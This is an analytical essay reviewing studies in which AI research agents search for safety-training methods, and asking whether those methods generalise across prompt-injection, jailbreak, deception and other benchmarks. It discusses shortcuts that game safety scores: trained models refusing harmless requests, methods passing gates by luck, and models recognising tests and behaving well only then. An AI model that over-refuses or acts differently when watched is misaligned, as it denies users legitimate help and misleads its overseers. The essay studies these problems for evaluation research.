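The main search scored methods on the first three of these benchmarks and would have given this method a zero, because it worsened the result on one of them. The main search's winner had a geometric mean of 79%. No benchmark can contribute more than 100%, so that winner must have closed at least 49% of the headroom on each of the three ($0.79^3\approx0.49$). The agents were therefore able to find a method that worked on all three, but the search with one benchmark did not find it.

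The researchers write that what the agents found was specific to the surface of one benchmark. They base this on the two Tensor Trust results and do not discuss InjecAgent there, although their chart includes it. The method did almost as well on InjecAgent, the main study's hidden benchmark, as on the benchmark that guided the search, so it would easily have passed the main study's hidden test.

This weakens the comparison considerably. A method from a search with one benchmark also succeeded on InjecAgent, so success there can't show that prompt-injection methods need several scored benchmarks. The main study's winner could have closed at most 31 percentage points more of the headroom than the single-benchmark method did. The single-benchmark method's two poor results were both on Tensor Trust attacks, which come from one online game, so it succeeded on one new source and failed on another.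 It may have done well on InjecAgent because that benchmark, like Open-Prompt-Injection, places the attacker's instruction inside data the model is working on.

The jailbreak experiment was larger. Three teams of eight agents worked on the same model, Phi-4-mini, and each team saw scores from a different benchmark. Together they trained and scored 453 methods, an average of 151 per team. The main jailbreak search tried 152, so any difference between the two kinds of search is unlikely to be due to the number of attempts.

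| Scored benchmark | Headroom closed by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

The researchers evaluated each team's winner on three measures the team had not optimized. On average, its scores differed from the untrained model's by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so almost none of the gain seemed to carry over.

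That average is hard to interpret because it mixes resistance to jailbreaks with willingness to answer harmless requests. According to a fuller chart caption in the web version by Chen and colleagues, it combines scores on the other two jailbreak benchmarks with the share of harmless requests that the model still answers. Suppose a method raises one jailbreak score by 0.20, lowers the other by 0.05, and lowers the share of harmless requests answered by 0.15. The average change is zero, even though the method made the model much more resistant to one set of attacks.

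For each team, one of the three scores rose and the other two fell. Two of these scores come from the unseen jailbreak benchmarks, so every team got worse on at least one of them. Some of these declines may be within the noise, but none of the three winners improved on both benchmarks.

The jailbreak runs are therefore better evidence than the prompt-injection run that searching with one benchmark is risky. The most useful comparison would be between the three winners on StrongREJECT, but the researchers do not report it. StrongREJECT was hidden from the main jailbreak search and from the teams that worked on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, so this comparison would show directly how much the extra benchmarks helped on unseen data.

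### The number of benchmarks and the number of sources

The study compares one scored benchmark with three to five, but doesn't test two or add benchmarks one at a time, so it can't show whether a second benchmark provides most of the benefit or whether a fifth adds anything. It also covers only two of the ten failures and uses a single team for each benchmark. Repeated runs of the same search can end at quite different scores, so with one team per benchmark, chance could strongly affect the results.

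Counting benchmarks also overstates their variety, because in most of the failures the benchmarks came from only two separate sources. The main jailbreak search, for example, used HarmBench and two sets of attacks from JailbreakBench.

The deception results suggest that benchmarks may not need to come from separate sources. The scored benchmarks all came from one source, yet the method improved the model on DeceptionBench and also worked on a model 4.5 times as large. Different formats within one collection may sometimes provide enough variety. Deception methods may also transfer easily, and a search using only one part of MASK might have done as well. Running that search would take little compute, since each method trains for only half an hour.

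Two of the ten hidden benchmarks have a similar weakness, so they are worse evidence than the other eight. For power seeking, the agents' scores came partly from text-adventure games in the MACHIAVELLI collection, and the hidden test used other games from it. For privacy, the hidden test was a set of questions about European data-protection law from a benchmark on which the agents were already trying to improve scores. A method could pass these tests by relying on how the questions are phrased or the answers are labeled in either collection.

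Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible by default, because it is hard to predict which one will lead to a general method. This is a sensible precaution, but an experiment by He and colleagues gives cleaner evidence for checking other tasks during a search. They added audit checks to an otherwise unchanged loop, and transfer improved.

### Tuning an agent on 1, 5, 10 and 30 tasks

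Goldie and colleagues tested three open language models as research agents on a fixed set of tasks from DiscoGen, their task generator, which gives each task discovery datasets and hidden ones. They compared the agents' algorithms with standard human-written code and summarized the results as Elo ratings, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of comparisons.

| | Rating on discovery datasets | Rating on hidden datasets |
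|---|---|---|
| Standard code | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral2 | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 |

DeepSeek's algorithms were rated 98 points below the standard code on the discovery datasets and 146 points below it on the hidden ones. At those ratings, they would beat it in about 36% and 30% of comparisons, respectively. Devstral2 also fell further behind on the hidden datasets, but GPT-OSS came closer. The researchers see signs that agents overfit to the datasets they experiment on. The evidence is weak, because each rating is uncertain by about 20 points and the hidden datasets also took longer to run. Ratings are relative too, so they can't show whether every algorithm did worse on the hidden datasets.

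Agents often overfit by writing code that assumed inputs of the same size as those in the discovery datasets, so the code failed on data of any other size. Including one discovery dataset with inputs of a different size would expose this immediately.

A second experiment with DiscoGen did vary the number of tasks in steps. Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised a research agent's instructions 30 times, aiming for algorithms that would do well on hidden datasets. The 30 revisions either all used the same task or were spread over 5, 10 or 30 randomly generated tasks. The researchers then tested the finished instructions on new tasks, some from areas of machine learning that had appeared during the revisions and some from areas that had not.

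| Tasks used for tuning | Familiar areas: discovery | Familiar areas: hidden | New areas: discovery | New areas: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 979 | 983 |
| 5 | 1063 | 978 | 985 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1031 | 1000 |
| 30 | 1047 | 1067 | 1005 | 1024 |

Ratings on hidden datasets rise with each increase in the number of tasks, in both familiar and new areas. Most of these gains are too small to distinguish from noise, since each rating is uncertain by about 25 points in familiar areas and 30 in new ones. Going from 1 task to 30 added 102 points in familiar areas, well beyond the noise. In new areas it added 41, which is just small enough to be due to chance.

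The ratings on discovery datasets show no such trend. Someone who looked only at these ratings for the familiar areas would have picked the instructions tuned on 5 tasks, which are rated 89 points below the best instructions on hidden data. Instructions tuned on few tasks also focused on the details of those tasks, while those tuned on 30 gave more general advice about machine learning and discovery.

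This is the clearest evidence that more tasks help, because the number of revisions stayed the same. But it is indirect evidence about Anthropic's suggestion. The tuning changed an agent's instructions rather than a training method, and the scores that guided the tuning already included results on datasets hidden from the agent.

### Learning rules from more varied games

Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025, *Nature*), at Google DeepMind, discovered a reinforcement learning algorithm with a different kind of automated search, in which no language model proposed ideas. The learning rule was a neural network that determined how game-playing agents adjusted their behavior after each experience. At first the rule was random. Many agents used it at the same time, each in its own game, and the search repeatedly adjusted the rule to improve their performance.

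A rule that suits only one game gains little in such a search, because the agents in all the other games use it too. The researchers made one version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. It also worked in ProcGen and DMLab-30, two collections of games that were not part of the search, even though the player sees and can do very different things in them. The researchers then added both collections to the search to make Disco103, and tested the two versions on three further games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban.

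The Disco57 paper reports that discovered rules get better as the number, variety and complexity of the training games increase. This agrees with the results from DiscoGen, but the step from Disco57 to Disco103 changed all three at once, so it can't show that variety was the cause. Disco57 learned from dozens of games, far more than the three to five benchmarks available to Anthropic's agents. Disco57's success outside Atari and the deception result both suggest that a single collection can be enough if its members differ sufficiently from one another.

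### Agents that learned from four sciences

Experience in several domains doesn't guarantee improvement. In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) studied four systems that revise their own memory, instructions or tools as they work. Each system worked on 38 modeling tasks, such as forecasting surface water, from physics, chemistry, the life sciences, and the earth and space sciences. The researchers then froze each revised system and compared it with its original version on 20 new tasks from the same sciences. They also made versions of each system that learned from only one science, using 9 or 10 tasks. The last column averages each system's four single-science versions.

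| System | Change after 38 tasks from four sciences | Average change after tasks from one science |
|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | +1.4% | +1.2% |
| InternAgent-1.5 | +1.1% | +1.1% |
| HyperAgents | −1.6% | −0.7% |
| SIA-H | −3.3% | −0.9% |

Two of the four systems got worse after learning from all four sciences. No system had a clear advantage over learning from one science, even with about four times as many tasks from more varied sources. The changes after 38 tasks were small, each less than twice its standard error, so there is little evidence that the two systems deteriorated. The experiment does show that broad experience brought no large benefit.

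Much of this was not multi-domain testing in Anthropic's sense. SIA-H went through the tasks one after another, revised its tools twice on each, and kept the final version. It did not check whether a revision made for the last task had damaged performance on the first. EvoScientist never received a score on the hidden answers. Only HyperAgents tested every candidate version on all 38 tasks and kept the one with the best overall score, but it produced just four new candidates. That left very few versions to choose from, compared with the roughly 150 methods in a typical search by Anthropic's agents.

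A sensible rule that HyperAgents stored as a lesson from its training tasks failed on new data. Validation scores on those tasks had overstated the accuracy of the models it chose, so it adopted a rule to submit the simplest model whenever several had nearly the same score. One of the new tasks was to predict the flow of carbon dioxide at a site for an unseen year, using that year's weather. With only three earlier years for validation, the scores were so noisy that very different models counted as nearly tied. In two of three runs, the system submitted the historical average for each month and time of day, which ignores the weather. In the third, it blended this average with a model that used the weather. All three runs did worse than the original system, which had used the weather data every time.

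A version of HyperAgents that had learned only from physics made a related mistake. It had concluded that simple, smooth models do better on small scientific datasets, and its life-science score fell from 0.499 to 0.481, a drop of about five standard errors. By contrast, EvoScientist learned from chemistry tasks that its validation data should resemble the final test data. That lesson left its chemistry score unchanged but raised its physics score from 0.505 to 0.541, mainly on two tasks that required predictions beyond the observed range. The lesson transferred well because the agent had to examine the new task before choosing a method, whereas the rules about simple models fixed the choice in advance. Xu and colleagues suggest that agents should record the conditions under which each lesson helped, so that they can tell when it no longer applies.

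## What multi-domain testing misses, and when generality is not needed

Testing in more domains filters out shortcuts that work in only some of them, but not shortcuts that work in all of them. In safety training, an obvious example is refusing more requests. A model that refuses everything never helps with a crime or tells a lie, so almost all of its safety scores go up. Some research also has no trustworthy score in any domain. A method that works on only one model may still be good enough if an agent can search again for the next model.

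### Refusing harmless requests

Chen and colleagues encountered this shortcut when they moved from small models to GLM-4-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Twelve agents spent a week looking for ways to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behavior at once. The highest of their 340 scores was 48.02 out of 100, but the researchers rejected that method because the trained model refused too many harmless requests. The best method they accepted scored 21.61. The table shows how much of the headroom each method closed, starting with the behavior where the rejected method led by the most.

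| Behavior | Rejected method | Best accepted method | Lead of the rejected method, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment or hate | 88.3% | 32.5% | 55.8 |
| Sycophancy or delusion | 64.5% | 16.7% | 47.8 |
| Self-harm | 57.8% | 13.3% | 44.5 |
| Harmful uplift (help with causing harm) | 43.2% | 9.4% | 33.8 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 73.7% | 42.5% | 31.2 |
| Deception | 48.6% | 22.9% | 25.7 |
| Sexual content | 76.7% | 53.7% | 23.0 |
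| Emotional reliance | 30.2% | 14.2% | 16.0 |
| Misinformation | 17.8% | 11.8% | 6.0 |
| Child safety | 30.9% | 37.8% | −6.9 |

The rejected method did better on nine of the ten behaviors. Combining the scores more strictly would not have ruled it out, because it has the better arithmetic mean, geometric mean and worst case. It would probably also have done better on a hidden benchmark of harmful requests.

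Catching this shortcut requires a measure that gets worse when the model refuses more. Chen and colleagues used a gate for over-refusal, the refusal of reasonable requests. A gate is a pass-or-fail check that rejects a method for damaging something the score does not measure. The AI judge that rated unsafe behavior in each conversation also rated over-refusal from 1 (best) to 10. Of the 73 methods that failed at least one gate, 69 failed the over-refusal gate, and 63 failed only that one. Every method that scored between 21.61 and 48.02 failed it.

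Adding over-refusal to the score as an eleventh domain would have worked less well than using it as a gate, which rejects a method that fails it however large the gain in safety. Under the coverage-weighted score, a method that makes one of the eleven domains worse loses only one-eleventh of its score, so the rejected method would still have scored about 43.7 ($48.02\times10/11$).

The same thing happened on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, where all 12 rejected methods that outscored the winner failed the over-refusal gate. It also happened in the jailbreak searches that used a single benchmark. On StrongREJECT, the methods that failed the over-refusal gate closed 95.2% of the headroom, compared with 43.1% for the accepted ones. One method left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests, although the gate required 58%.

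These comparisons don't show how much of the extra score came from refusing, because the rejected method may also have taught the model something useful. A useful control would be to train a copy of the model only to refuse more often and measure its score, much as coin-flip rewards served as a control in mathematics. The results also don't prove that a safer model has to be less helpful. Chen and colleagues note that 21.61 is only the result of a week of searching, and that a better method may exist.

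Another shortcut that could work in every domain is to recognize tests and behave well only during them. The researchers added a check to reject methods that made the model show more awareness of being evaluated. But the judge can only rate what appears in the conversation, so a model that recognized tests without showing it would pass.

### What the gates let through

A gate can only catch damage that its designers thought to test for, and it lets some of that damage through. In their ten main searches, Chen and colleagues checked each trained model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 grade-school math problems and 200 prompts that test whether a model follows precise instructions. They rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's.

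Instruction-following got worse in all ten searches, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Every winning method still passed the gate. The researchers acknowledge that a drop had to exceed roughly 11 to 13 points to fail, so passing the gate could rule out a collapse but not show that the model's abilities were unchanged.

The rule about overlapping intervals is partly responsible. Suppose the untrained model follows 70% of the 200 prompts and the trained one follows 60%. Their intervals, about 64% to 76% and 53% to 67%, overlap, so the method passes. An ordinary test of the difference would reject it, because a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3.5% of the time if the models were equally good at following prompts. Comparing the two models prompt by prompt would probably be even more sensitive. With 800 prompts, the intervals would be half as wide, and the overlap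 rule would detect drops of about 6 points.

Agents also tend to end up with methods right at a gate's limit. If more refusing brings a higher score, the best method that passes will usually barely pass. The winner on the 32-billion-parameter model had an over-refusal rating of 1.047, and the lower end of its interval was 1.024, exactly the gate's limit. The winner on the larger model passed by 0.001. When hundreds of methods are near the limit, some will pass because of a lucky measurement, so it makes sense to check the winner again on fresh conversations.

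In this case, the damage that got through was small. If the judge gave each over-refusal a 9 and every other conversation a 1, the accepted method's rating would correspond to about 3 over-refusals in 548 conversations, and the rejected method's rating of 1.871 to about 60. But an AI auditor was trying to provoke unsafe behavior in these conversations, so they may contain few ordinary user requests. The gate could therefore miss a model that has become less helpful in everyday use.

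### Progress at the top of the leaderboard

Past some point, a higher combined score may also stop making behavior safer. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues took four methods from different leaderboard positions and ran 100 simulated conversations with each trained model. The leaderboard included only methods that passed the capability gate and improved every scored benchmark. The table shows the judge's average ratings, where 1 is safest.

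| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Better than about 10% of methods | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, a mid-ranked method improved results by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. On deception, the mid-ranked method did slightly better than the winner, though the difference is within the noise. The low-ranked deception method left the model less safe than it would have been without training, although it had improved all three deception benchmarks at least slightly.

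The researchers present this plateau as an open question. They tested only four methods for each of two failures, which is too few to distinguish a real plateau from slow improvement. Their confidence intervals for deception are consistent with the winner being about 0.65 points safer than the middle method, nearly a third of the middle method's gain over no training.

If the plateau is real, it could have several causes. The highest scores may be partly luck, so the winner may not be much better than the methods below it. Late in a search, agents may also be fitting their methods to the formats of the scored benchmarks, which the auditor's invented conversations don't share. On prompt injection, the ratings were already close to the safest possible score, which left little room for improvement. This can't explain a plateau on deception, where the winner was still rated 5.7. Auditing many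 more methods and rescoring them on new benchmark questions would help distinguish these explanations.

### The cost of more domains

Every added domain makes each attempt slower, so an agent has time for fewer attempts. A typical August search tried one method every 1.6 agent-hours, or about 150 in all. If ten more benchmarks added an hour to each attempt, the same agents would try about 92 methods in the same total time.

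Trading some later attempts for more varied tests would probably lower the best score only a little. If the methods' scores were independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of 150 would average 2.65 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 92 about 2.5. Real searches build on earlier attempts, so losing some could lower the best score by more than this. But Chen and colleagues found that, on average across the ten searches, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. The trade therefore looks worthwhile, especially if the top half of the leaderboard adds little real safety.

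Testing on several domains takes much more computing if each domain needs its own training run. The August agents trained one model and tested it on several benchmarks. In the April study, each method needed a new student for each of chat, mathematics and code, so scoring it on all three would have roughly tripled the computing. One compromise is to try every idea on one domain and train on the others only if the idea looks promising. This saves computing but discards ideas that fail on the first domain and would have worked on the others.

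### Research without a trustworthy score

Testing on more domains helps only if their scores measure what people care about. In the UK AI Security Institute paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that important parts of alignment research have no such score. They worry that even agents with no intent to sabotage the research could produce convincing but mistaken evidence that a dangerous system is safe.

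They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, from fuzzy ones, which lack clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus, are still easy to judge. The worrying ones are "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Developers who want to know whether a new system is safe face at least two of these: judging how much an honesty benchmark reveals about behavior in situations too dangerous to test, and combining many results that may share the same mistake.

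A simple calculation shows why shared mistakes matter so much. Suppose ten studies find a system safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is about one in ten million. Now suppose they also share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that all ten are misleading if it is. With $s$ for the chance that the shared assumption is false and $p$ for each study's own chance of error, the probability that all $n$ studies mislead is

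$$s+(1-s)\,p^n .$$

That is just over 5% for ten studies, and adding a hundred more would not lower it. Testing in more domains has the same limit when all the scores depend on one judge or one idea of safety.

Bowkis and colleagues expect mistakes in agents' research to be harder to find than mistakes in people's. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the tested model that it is in a test. And copies of one model are likely to miss the same mistakes. Agents may eventually invent their own measures of alignment, as people invented PGR, and any flaw in such a measure would affect all the research that optimizes it.

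In most sciences, later work exposes errors like these. Researchers try something, observe the outcome and update. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) argues that alignment research may lack tasks where this process is safe. If researchers can find out whether a powerful system is dangerous only by deploying it, the correction may come too late.

One reply is that readers who know that agents' papers contain hidden errors will draw weaker conclusions from them, so the main harm will be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This seems right, but readers need some idea of how many errors the papers share to decide how much weaker their conclusions should be. Another reply comes from engineering, where testers list the situations a machine should handle and measure how many of them their tests have covered. People can then count part of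 what they would otherwise have to judge, although covering many situations is still useless if the test is irrelevant.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith (2025) is more hopeful about experimental work, because it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. He worries more about conceptual research, which is harder to check against experiments.

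Chen and colleagues avoid part of the problem by choosing failures that have public benchmarks, so they can judge each method by an evaluation fixed in advance. This works well for those ten failures, but it still depends on human judgment because people chose the benchmarks and the gates. The researchers included the over-refusal gate only because they already knew that refusing is the easiest way to look safe. Without it, the method that scored 48.02 would have won.

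New and rare failures are harder still, because without a benchmark an agent has no score to improve. Chen and colleagues propose two ideas for future work: training a model to predict the failures of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier generations, and building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a test.

### Searching again on each target

An agent's methods don't have to transfer between models if the agent can run a new search on every model that needs one. In that case, a method that works on only one model is not a failure, although we have counted it as one so far.

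The August experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 worked this way. It reached 65% of the headroom, compared with 72% for the released model. Chen and colleagues started from a version that had received some alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives its commercial models. The agent was Claude Sonnet 5, which scores slightly lower than the early Opus on a general index of AI capability (156 compared with 158). It could write training data but not change the training method, and it tested more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours.

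The winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. Tülu 3, a published recipe for training open models, uses roughly 300,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The difference is partly because the early Opus had already learned some of this behavior, and a full recipe has to teach much more than these ten behaviors.

The gap between 65% and 72% is probably also a little wider than it appears. The 65% is the best of more than 50 scores on the audit that guided the search, whereas the researchers don't describe any such selection for the released model. Chen and colleagues warn that the result covers only the ten failures they measured, not alignment in general. They did not test whether the gains last through extensive later reinforcement learning on other tasks.

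A study of industrial machines makes a broader case for this approach. Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026), in *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, gave agents the task of predicting wear and failure in equipment such as bearings, batteries and jet engines. For each task, an agent received data from some machines and had two hours to write a program, which the researchers then ran on machines or operating conditions the agent had never seen. The agent got no feedback about its accuracy on them. They repeated this on 24 public datasets and scored each program by

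$$S=100\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{E}{B}\right),$$

where $E$ is the program's error and $B$ is the average error of two simple standard models. A score of 50 means that the agent halved the error.

GPT-6 Astra had the highest average, 43.0, and conventional AutoML systems reached less than half of that. The researchers also implemented methods from 20 published papers on four of the datasets, and only 6 of the 30 implementations beat Astra's own design. The best published methods still won on two of the four datasets, but an engineer would have had to know which paper to pick.

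To find out where the agents' advantage came from, Chen, Zeng and Barros described each finished design in a few hundred words, without code, and gave the description to a different agent to carry out. When Astra followed a weaker agent's plan, its score fell to about that agent's level, so its advantage had not come from programming skill. The researchers then had agents write plans without seeing any data. When the same agent carried out the plans, Astra's scored only about 1.5 points higher than the weaker agent's, compared with 6 to 13 points higher when both had worked on the data. Most of Astra's advantage therefore came from what it learned from each set of machines.

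They argue from this evidence that generality is moving from the model to the "modeler", the agent that builds a new model for each machine. Each model can be narrow as long as the agent can build a good one wherever someone needs it.

Multi-domain testing is still necessary, but as a test of the agent, because to trust an agent with a new machine, people need to know how well it does on many different machines. Even 24 datasets give only a rough estimate, since the 95% interval for Astra's average runs from 32.4 to 53.8.

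A good average also doesn't guarantee a good result on the next machine. In nearly one run in ten, Astra delivered a program that did worse than the simple models. The score counts these runs as zero, however bad they were. If scores could go down to −100, Astra's average would fall to 33.8, below the 37.7 of another agent, Kimi K3. Every new search therefore needs its own held-out test on the machine or model being studied.

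Running a new search on the target model removes the need for a method to transfer between models, but the result still has to work in new situations. A program for a jet engine has to work on engines the agent has not seen, and a dataset made for Opus 4.8 has to make the model behave well when users say things no auditor tried. Scoring on varied benchmarks is useful for this even if nobody applies the method to another model.

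### When the target is out of reach

Searching again is practical when each attempt is quick. Astra averaged 32 minutes of active work per industrial task, and Sonnet 5 tested a new dataset roughly every 70 minutes. If each attempt needed a two-week training run, 50 attempts in a row would take almost two years. Researchers looking for a better way to pre-train a very large model are closer to that situation, so they have to search on small models and hope for a better result than in the trial on Claude Sonnet 4.

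A capable agent also needs access to the target. Many factories can't let their data leave the site, so they would have to use a model small enough to run on their own computers. Chen, Zeng and Barros tested whether such a model could follow Astra's plans instead of making its own. The small model delivered a working program half as often with the plans as without them, and its average score was no higher. Simplifying the plans did not solve the problem.

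A search also fails if nobody can measure the problem it is supposed to fix. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 10,000, and the auditor's scenarios don't make it more likely. An audit of 548 conversations would have about a 5% chance of showing the behavior at least once, and the agent could not tell whether a change had made it rarer. Other failures may appear only after an AI system has worked on a task for days. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on such failures, and suggest training models to predict which experiments are worth running.

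The most serious case is a target that is unsafe to experiment on. Bowkis and colleagues note that researchers can reliably test alignment methods only on systems weaker than people, where mistakes are easier to notice and do less harm. The early Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable than the agent working on it, so that experiment provides little evidence about a much larger gap. For a system far more capable than its overseers, developers would need methods that still work when transferred from weaker models, and they might have to rely on a method before they could check that it does.
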